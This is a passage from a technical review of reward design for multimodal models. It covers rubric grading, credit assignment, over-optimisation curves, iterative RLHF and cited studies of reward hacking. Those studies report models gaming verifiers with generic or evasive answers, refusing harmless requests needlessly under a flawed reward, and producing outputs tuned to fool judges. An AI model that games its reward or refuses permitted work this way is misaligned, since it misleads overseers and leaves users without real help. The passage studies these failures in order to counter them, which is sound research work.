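The method hardly changed performance on documents. The score on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned pages, fell from 92.6% to 91.9%, and the score for reading charts rose by less than a point. There was little room to improve on DocVQA, and nearly three-quarters of the training questions were mathematical. The researchers had also classed their 1,000 training questions about documents as open-ended, so the reward model scored the responses, even though such questions often have one exact answer.

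The expense form would be just as hard to classify. A program can check the total but not the clarity of the explanation, so classifying the prompt as a whole means giving up one of the two checks. Yu and colleagues classify each criterion instead. For a criterion that a program can check, a language model finds the relevant value in the answer (such as "21.50") and the program compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, the language model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a written reference.

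The language model never receives the image, because it might read $23.22 from the receipt and credit the answer with a figure that the answer doesn't contain. When the model is used to extract a value, the researchers also withhold the correct value so that the model can't copy it.

They tested these precautions on answers designed to fool the system. It wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of those that worked through a problem but never gave a final answer. The rate rose to 14.1% when the model could use the image, 15.1% without the program and 15.7% when the correct values were exposed. Accuracy on normal answers stayed at about 95% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. During training, a model can find answers that exploit such errors and repeat them thousands of times.

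Because the language model doesn't see the image, it can't detect that a tip in the answer is made up if neither the rubric nor the written reference mentions tips.

Yu and colleagues used this reward to train a model with 30 billion parameters on three different datasets, and compared it with training that checked only the final answer. These are the averages over 15 tests of mathematics, counting, documents and general questions about images:

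| Training data | Final answer only | Criterion by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The untrained model averaged 73.5%, so checking the final answer produced most of the improvement. The rubric added 0.8 to 1.7 points, with larger gains on some mathematics and counting tests and less than a point on DocVQA. For each run, the researchers reported the saved version that did best on the same 15 tests, which probably raises all the figures a little.

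Leading AI models wrote the rubrics, which averaged about three criteria per prompt. The researchers acknowledge that rubric quality can limit the method. For visual puzzles in particular, the rubric writers had only the final answer to work from, so their criteria could cover little of what a model should identify before reaching it.

### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that files the whole expense claim has to open the photo, read the figures, fill in the form and submit it. The simplest reward comes from checking the submitted form. This leaves the agent free to work in any order, but a rejected form doesn't show which step went wrong. Working that out is called credit assignment.

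The usual version of GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit or blame. Comparing many attempts partly corrects for this. If the model opens the photo in every attempt but then misreads the total in half of them, the credit and blame for opening the photo cancel out, while misreading the total gets only blame.

The comparison works only if some attempts succeed, because the model learns nothing when they all score zero. Suppose each step goes right 90% of the time, any mistake ruins the claim, and training compares attempts in groups of eight. With 5 steps, 59% of attempts succeed and nearly every group contains a success. With 20 steps, 12% succeed and all eight attempts fail in about 35% of groups. With 50 steps, all eight fail in about 96% of groups.

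Another approach is the one that Liang and colleagues used for image generators, which credits each step with the change in a critic's estimate:

credit for step t = V_t − V_(t−1)

V_t is the estimated chance of success after step t, and the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the last estimate. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance:

| Step | Estimate afterwards | Credit by step | Credit from the result alone |
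|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the photo | 0.62 | +0.02 | −0.60 |
| Reads the total as $21.50 | 0.05 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| Fills in the other fields correctly | 0.05 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Submits the form, which is rejected | 0 | −0.05 | −0.60 |

The credits by step add up to −0.60, the difference between the result and the first estimate, but nearly all the blame now falls on the misreading. PPO's value model can supply such estimates, but they have to be accurate. If the value model doesn't detect that $21.50 is wrong, its estimate will stay high until the form comes back, and the blame will fall on submitting the form.

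A judge can also grade the steps directly. *Genesis* (2026) does this for reasoning about images, with a rubric that covers both the logic of the steps and the final answer. This can distinguish an agent that read $23.22 on the receipt from one that misread two figures and reached the right total by luck, whereas a check on the final figure would reward both equally.

But grading the steps doesn't by itself solve credit assignment. *Genesis* adds the rubric scores into a single reward for the whole response. The model learns that a response with one bad step is worse than one with none, but the update doesn't single out the bad step. Each step needs its own reward during training to do that.

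Finer rewards do not guarantee a better model, either. Gulhane and Indurthi also applied their method to a model trained with a separate reward for each token. That model averaged 44.2% on the three mathematics tests, slightly below the 45.5% they got without token-level rewards. They don't explore the reason, and one comparison on a small model can't show whether token-level rewards help in general.

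Step-by-step grading also takes more work and can penalise a good method that the grader didn't expect. If the total on a receipt is smudged, an agent might add the tax to the subtotal instead. A grader using a reference solution in which the total is read from the bottom line could mark that down, while a check on the finished form would accept it. Judging the result is often enough for a short task with a reliable final check. Step rewards become more useful as tasks get longer and successes rarer, or when a bad step does harm that the final result doesn't reveal, such as emailing the receipt to the wrong person.

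### Where human preference remains the best signal

Human preference is most useful for qualities that people recognise easily but can't define in advance. A program can check an expense form, but not whether a note to a manager about a late claim sounds apologetic or grovelling. A rubric could require "a suitable tone", but whoever applies it would still have to judge whether the tone is suitable.

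People can also compare whole answers to find what a rubric leaves out. The AI judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment detected the loss of concision and accuracy only when they judged without the rubric. The experiment doesn't show how people would have voted, but the same test with human labellers could catch faults that AI judges share with the model in training.

Preferences can even set a rubric's weights. If the reward is a weighted sum, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

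P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ w_k · [s_k(A) − s_k(B)])

The terse and fluent expense forms differ only in the total and the explanation, so the preference between them depends on the difference between the weights for those two features. If labellers who check the photo choose the terse form 95% of the time, the weight for the total must exceed the weight for clarity by about 2.9. If the labellers skip the photo and choose the fluent form 69% of the time, the fitted weight for clarity will be larger than the weight for a correct total.

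## When the score rises and the answers get worse

Suppose a reward model gives more credit for a clear explanation than for the right total on an expense form. Training a model against this score can help at first, because the model learns to fill in every field. Once the forms are complete, the easiest way to raise the score is to polish the explanations, even if the totals become less reliable. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better outputs. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

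### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation takes a lot of work, because people have to judge the model's outputs at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

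The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they then trained a language model against each proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

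R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model π_init, and d measures how far training has moved the model from that start. The constant α sets the early rate of gain, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which uses the same letter.) As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4:

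| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which is near d = 4.5, and returns to zero where log d = α/β, near d = 12.2. Beyond that distance the model is worse than it was before training, although its proxy reward may be the highest yet. The curve is fairly flat around the peak. At d = 3 the model has 94% of the maximum gain with less than half the KL divergence it would have at the peak, so stopping a little early sacrifices little reward.

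Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

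The larger language model gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model therefore didn't exploit the proxy sooner, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

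### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy reward aren't enough to explain why the answers get worse. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of true reward and half a point of noise, so the answers still improve on average as the score rises.

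The true reward can fall only if the relationship between the two scores changes during training. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than any it was trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which optimisation moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. With images, a text-only shortcut could have this effect, because a model can reproduce the favoured wording without using the photo.

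The gold model simplifies the problem because its labels are correct by definition. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this source of error. Such errors matter more for images, where answers are harder to check. With real labellers, the answers could get worse even while a gold model trained on those labellers' choices gave the answers higher scores.

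### How far to train

The best distance depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence budget for training, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality between answers. The limit depends on the smaller of K and log(pM). Setting K well below log(pM) leaves possible gains unused, while setting it well above risks over-optimisation.

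Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise that limit by 14%, to 4.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues also used a gold reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They either picked the best of several answers or re-weighted the starting model's answers by their scores. A curve of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers, so developers can't apply the same KL budget directly to PPO or GRPO.

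### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard against the model moving too far, but it did not improve the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty just made the model settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

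Later papers reach the same conclusion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against an AI judge, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. When a stronger judge evaluated the results, every version showed similar reward hacking. A simple explanation, given in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that a penalised model still maximises the same flawed score, only within a smaller region. The paper also notes that large training runs for reasoning have succeeded without the penalty.

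A penalty can reduce accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with an automatic check that accepts some hacks as well as correct answers. The penalty keeps the model close to its original mix of hacks and correct answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach. In one setting, training was reducing the share of hacks. Strengthening the penalty stopped this, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

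Updating the reference model during training may work better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested "reference resets", in which the current model periodically becomes the new reference. Gradually weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. The proposed explanation is that resets, unlike a weaker penalty towards the original reference, keep the model near outputs that the reward model already scores well and accurately.

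Early stopping is simple, but developers can't use the proxy reward to decide when to stop. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, quality may begin to fall before the proxy reward levels off. To stop at the right time, developers need a measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as regular human comparisons of the current model with the starting model.

Those comparisons don't have to find the exact peak. In the worked example, the true reward is 1.68 at d = 3, 1.79 at d = 4.5 and 1.70 at d = 6. A small human test could easily miss these differences, but missing them would do little harm. By d = 8 the reward has dropped to 1.35, a quarter below the peak. This larger drop is easier to detect and matters more.

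### Reward hacking in answers about images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a controlled study of models that answer questions about images. Most of the experiments used safety questions, in which the model receives a picture and a request and should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is dangerous. The researchers took the questions from public safety tests. A large AI model then sorted them as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote reference answers.

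They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, using GRPO with a small KL penalty. They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward depends on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". It ignores the image and almost everything else in the response.
- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for words that appear in the reference answer, and no longer favours refusing ambiguous questions.
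- The evidence-aware reward adds credit for mentioning things in the image. It subtracts points for words that appear neither in the reference answer nor in a prepared list of the image's contents.

The outcome-only reward has two weaknesses. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a benign request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. If the chance that a request is risky is p, refusing scores 9p − 3 points more than answering on average, so the model does best to refuse whenever p is above one third. The reward also favors refusing ambiguous requests, since refusing them always earns 2 points and answering them only 0.5.

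The reward also barely depends on what an answer says. If someone photographs a set of kitchen knives and asks which one is best for bread, "These are some useful kitchen items" gets about the same reward as an answer that names the serrated knife.

To evaluate the results, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer. It marked a response as reward hacking if, for example, the response refused needlessly or gave a generic reply. In a separate comparison, it scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of responses it marked as hacking when all the requests were clearly benign or clearly risky:

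| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding ambiguous requests raised the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. The rate also rose under the answer-aware reward, from 25.5% to 30.6%, so the bonus for refusing ambiguous requests can't be the only cause.

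Larger models hacked less, but the outcome-only reward was still unsafe. With that reward, the hacking rate at 32 billion parameters was 18.3%, and 54.9% of responses scored lower than before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware reward cut these figures to 11.9% and 26.4%.

Averages can hide this damage. Under the answer-aware reward, the average quality score rose for every model size, but more than a quarter of responses still got worse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose by only 0.01 points, and 41.7% of responses scored lower than before.

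Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among responses that earned a higher reward than their predecessors. That rate was higher than the overall rate in several settings, which they interpret as proof that training creates new failures. However, it doesn't show whether the earlier response had the same fault. The direct before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence because it shows that many responses got worse.

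A smaller experiment with questions about charts had a similar result. When the reward covered only the format of the answer, it grew 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

#### Three algorithms under an exploitable reward

To compare algorithms, the researchers used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request. Any other response gained 1 point if it contained "sorry" or "cannot" and lost 1 point if it didn't. They tested GRPO and two alternatives, RLOO and DAPO, on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO that clips updates differently.

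| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion |

The researchers recommend GRPO when developers aren't sure how reliable the reward is. They suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens the effect of extreme rewards. But GRPO was also the slowest of the three algorithms to raise its reward at the smallest size, so slower learning may explain some of its apparent resistance. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would help separate the two explanations.

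#### When a better verifier helps

The keyword version of credit for visual evidence raised the hacking rate at every size, although such credit might seem an obvious way to make a model look at the picture. A model could earn the credit by naming objects without using them in its answer. For example, it could refuse to help choose a bread knife and add that the picture shows knives, a board and a table.

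For questions about charts, the researchers replaced the keyword check with an AI judge that examined the image and decided whether it supported the response. This lowered the hacking rate to 8.5%, from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the keyword results came from safety questions and the judge's results came from charts. The same judge model also measured hacking at the end, so training may have taught the model to satisfy that particular judge as well as to use the image.

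All the rewards in this study were automatic, and the final judge was an AI model, so the results apply to human feedback only by analogy. A reward model trained on people's choices is also an imperfect proxy, but its errors may be different and harder to exploit. The closest case with human labels is LLaVA-RLHF, where ordinary training raised the general quality score without reducing hallucination.

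### Reward hacking in image generators

Over-optimisation is visible in the pictures image generators produce. According to Liang and colleagues, a generator trained on a human-preference reward tends to repeat the same styles, colours and layouts. Training on GenEval, the automatic check for the requested objects, often produces pictures with the right objects and little or no background. If the prompt asks for a receipt beside a blue cup, a picture of the two against a blank wall would get full marks.

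In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on several rewards. HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. Rewards for matching the prompt, including one based on an object detector, led to simpler scenes with the object in the centre. All the rewards led to structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

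The researchers then tested whether reward models could detect such faults. They used 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had judged faulty and one they had judged sound. The eight existing rewards they tested scored between 39% and 68%, where guessing would score 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a warped racket as a racket.

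To address this weakness, they built ArtifactReward by refining the instructions to a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images. It scored 80% on the same test. They then added it to the other rewards during training. These are GPT-4o's ratings for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Matches the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
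|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but reduced aesthetic quality somewhat. But the harm depends on the model. GPT-4o rated the 1-billion-parameter version's pictures as more realistic after training on any of these rewards than before.

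#### Several rewards at once

In the table, combining HPS with the object detector also recovered the lost realism, because each reward limits some shortcuts the other allows. But Hong and colleagues still found over-saturated colours and distorted objects, since neither reward penalises a malformed limb.

Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they added HPS to GenEval. The pictures kept the requested objects and regained their backgrounds, but the shortcuts returned with enough training, so the team still recommends early stopping. A KL penalty slowed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

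Using multiple rewards can also miss faults that appear only across many pictures. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, generated 64 images for each prompt and measured how much they differed. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with one common method roughly halved this diversity, from 0.302 to 0.155, while the average score from ImageReward, a reward model for human preferences, rose from 0.84 to 1.22. Because ImageReward scores one picture at a time, a generator can score well while producing almost the same picture every time.

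Another method, trained on GenEval and several preference rewards, achieved a much higher ImageReward score of 1.48, but its diversity was only 0.102. The version trained on GenEval alone had a diversity of 0.109, so the extra rewards had not improved diversity.

In one series of experiments, strengthening the KL penalty raised diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, but with an even stronger penalty, the model no longer reliably reached the target GenEval score. The penalty applies to individual denoising steps, so it controls the diversity of the finished images only indirectly.

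Passaro and colleagues therefore added a reward that depends on the pictures as a group:

extra reward = average distance from the model's other pictures − average distance from the original model's pictures

The first term encourages variety and the second discourages pictures unlike anything the original model would make. At the higher of the two GenEval targets, this reward and two related ones gave diversity scores between 0.193 and 0.225, compared with 0.174 for the best KL penalty. They made each training step 3% to 9% longer. Diversity was still well below the original model's 0.302. Staying close to the original model also preserves its biases.

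#### Removing a failing reward

The accuracy of individual reward models may matter more than their number. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models on human choices between images. Accuracy ranged from 60% for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, to 88% for a preference model called HP. When they trained a generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7% over 400 steps while its HP score fell by 4%.

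Their method starts with all four reward models and has GPT-4o regularly check the pictures for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks added only about 0.4% overhead to training. This is a practical form of early stopping because training can continue with the more reliable rewards. The method also sets a separate target for each prompt, since the highest achievable score varies between prompts.

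Ba and colleagues then asked ten people to compare pictures for 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the full method to the original generator in 76% of comparisons, to training on HP alone in 61%, and to a weighted mixture of all four rewards in 80%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the early checks, because the method changed several things at once. But the mixture did worse against the full method than HP alone, which suggests that adding weaker reward models to a good one can make the pictures worse.

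## Repeating the loop with fresh labels

A reward model learns from the outputs of one version of a model, then has to score the outputs of later versions. Suppose a receipt-reading model adds an invented tip in 1% of its answers. If labellers compare 1,000 random pairs of these answers, only about 20 pairs will have the tip in only one answer, which may be too few to teach the reward model that invented tips are wrong. If it scores answers with invented tips slightly too high, training makes them more common, perhaps 20% of all answers, but the reward model still has only those 20 pairs as evidence about them. The reward model is now stale, because its labels no longer cover what the model writes. Comparing 1,000 random pairs of the new answers would provide about 320 such pairs.

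Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They trained a model to write short stories and refreshed the reward model several times with grades of the latest stories from an "expert", which was a stronger AI model. They then retrained the original model separately with the reward model from each round. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's, but after several hundred training steps the later ones agreed better. Training with the reward model from the second or third round matched the results of training on the expert's own grades, but training with the one from the first round, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. The later reward models had also learned from more grades in total, but the extra grades helped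 mainly on the new kinds of story.

### One round, step by step

A full round repeats the original procedure with the current model's outputs. In round t:

1. The current model, π_(t−1), writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The developers choose which answers to label, since labellers can't compare them all.
3. Labellers judge the chosen pairs, and the developers combine the new pairs with some or all of the old ones to form the dataset D_t.
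4. A reward model r_t trains on D_t.
5. Training against r_t produces a new model, π_t. It can start from the current model or from an earlier one.
6. People compare answers from π_t and π_(t−1) to prompts that were not used in training.
7. If the new model wins, the developers release it, and it writes the answers for the next round. If it loses, they keep the old model and try an earlier saved version from step 5 or collect more labels.

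Formal accounts often stop at step 5. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a version that adds one comparison, refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, updates the model and starts again. In practice the last two steps matter, because a bad update can be hard to undo. In some experiments, Ye and Benton had the expert grade 100 answers every 50 training steps and refreshed the reward model when the grades fell noticeably.

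### The early evidence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected labels throughout training. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair, while the agent and the reward model continued training.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start, and the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. The labels in this comparison came from the game's true score, not from people, so human error can't explain the failure.

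Christiano and colleagues still collected more labels early on. They reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so they collected about the same number of labels during each doubling of the training time. This gave the reward model a good start while leaving some labels for situations the agent reached later.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to a chat assistant in an early part of the Claude project. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few high-quality answers. They had crowd workers compare answers from the best assistant so far, added the results to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and assistant. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023),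 rounds typically took a week. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which limits how much can be learned from new comparisons. The team therefore had several versions of the assistant answer crowd workers at once.

They then tested whether fresh data was better than the same amount of old data. They trained one 52-billion-parameter assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of early outputs, and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: early outputs, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and outputs from the repeated rounds. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is strong evidence because the test used real human labels and held the amount of data constant, but it can't separate the benefit of the repeated rounds from that of the picked answers.

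Fresh comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model predicted the preferred answer in 74% of comparisons between early outputs, 70% of those between picked answers and 67% of those from the repeated rounds. As answers improve, the differences between them get smaller.

Meta also collected human preferences in successive batches for Llama 2 (2023). It started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mix throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the Llama 2 and Claude projects as evidence that repeating the loop significantly improves a model. But when the dataset grows with every batch, later models could be better because they have more labels as well as fresher ones. Only the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues separates these effects.

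### From one batch to continuous updates

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter text model:

- One-off labelling collects every comparison on the original model's answers.
- Periodic labelling trains a new reward model and a new language model after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the labels so far.
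- Online labelling makes small updates to both models after every 64 comparisons.
- Online labelling with exploration also selects the pairs that are likely to be most informative.

The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one-off labelling with 200,000. The researchers project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but their training set contained only 200,000 prompts, each with one comparison, so the projection goes far beyond their data.

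With frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers' basic update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the predicted chance that people would prefer that answer to its rival. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

In these experiments, a reward model stood in for human raters. It was built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences, and it both supplied the training labels and scored the final results. The experiments therefore measure how quickly a model trained under each schedule learns the preferences of one fixed reward model, including any mistaken ones.

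### Refreshing the reward with written critiques

Ye and Benton wanted to use as little expert time as possible on tasks that no program can check. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert who graded them. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Both experts wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100, and the reward model in each setting was a copy of the model being trained.

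To set a ceiling, the researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain they could recover with fewer expert scores. A reward model given only the expert's grading instructions recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before quality began to fall.

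One way to refresh the reward model was to rewrite its rubric. The expert model wrote a new one based on recent answers and both sets of grades. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert grades, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For plans, the new rubric did no better than the original.

Fine-tuning the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

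| Task and schedule | Grades at the start | Grades added per refresh | Steps between refreshes | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, lightest | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The critiques were essential. When the researchers discarded them and trained a reward model on the scores alone, with as much data as in the heavy schedule, quality began to fall within 200 steps of every refresh. Each refresh restored the reward model's agreement with the expert only temporarily. The scores didn't include reasons, so the reward model may have relied on clues that stopped indicating quality as the stories changed.

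Even the lightest schedule, with three refreshes, uses 7,500 critiques, which would take real experts 2,500 hours at 20 minutes each. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. Real experts would also disagree with one another more than repeated runs of one AI model do.

### Two multimodal loops

Recent multimodal work repeats parts of the loop without collecting new human labels. *DT2IT-MRM* describes a reward model that helps clean its own training data. The initial data contained 470,000 preference pairs. For 337,000 of these, GPT-5.2 had scored the answers with access to a reference answer. The rest came from human choices between generated images.

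Each round adds public preference datasets, which contain many wrong labels. Several reward models vote on which answer in each pair is better. Among the labels that the vote contradicts, the method reverses the half with the strongest votes against them. It then keeps the pairs where the project's latest reward model agrees with the label. For the rest, several AI models compare the two answers in both orders, and a majority decides. The reward model trains on the combined data, helps clean it again, and then retrains.

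| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Initial pairs and uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| After the first round | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| After the second round | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding the public data without cleaning it lowered accuracy on the two larger benchmarks. Cleaning the data prevented this drop and raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 4.4 points, but accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench ended at its starting level. The second-round rise on MM-RLHF's test, which is very small, probably came from adding MM-RLHF's own training data.

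This loop corrects wrong labels but not staleness, because no model writes new answers for it. It can also preserve mistakes. If a dataset's label and the current reward model's scores both rank an answer with an invented tip higher, the pair passes the check and no other model reviews it.

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does use new answers. Its method, PrefMind, trains two copies of a vision-language model together, a Generator and a Critic. Suppose people preferred "The total was $23.22" to "The total was $21.50". The Critic takes the receipt and both answers as input, writes a critique and picks one answer. The Generator reads the critique, makes its own choice and explains it, and the Critic then revises its verdict. Each model gains a point for matching the human label and loses one for missing it. The scores are adjusted further when the discussion corrects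 the Critic's first choice or changes it from right to wrong.

If both models reach the right answer, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred one. The Critic compares the two versions without being told which is new, and its choice becomes the Generator's reward. Pairs that either model gets wrong go into a queue for another attempt. Between 21% and 35% of these repeat attempts succeeded, and the rate rose during training.

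The 8-billion-parameter version's average score on eight tests rose from 72.9 to 76.4. PPO, the best alternative, reached 74.7. The 4-billion-parameter version also came first, but at 2 billion parameters both GRPO and DPO did better. Zou and colleagues suggest that small models may not be able to turn a discussion of preferences into better answers.

All the human labels come from 39,369 existing pairs. These labels keep the Critic accurate on old answers, but only the Critic judges the new ones. If the Generator starts making a kind of error that the old pairs don't cover, no person is checking the new answers to catch it.

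### Which outputs to label

Labelling a random pair of answers is simple, but *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that labellers may never see the best answer if the model rarely generates it. If the probability of generating it is 1 in 1,000, a random pair includes it about 0.2% of the time. Sampling 16 answers raises this chance to 1.6%, but someone still has to select it from the 16.

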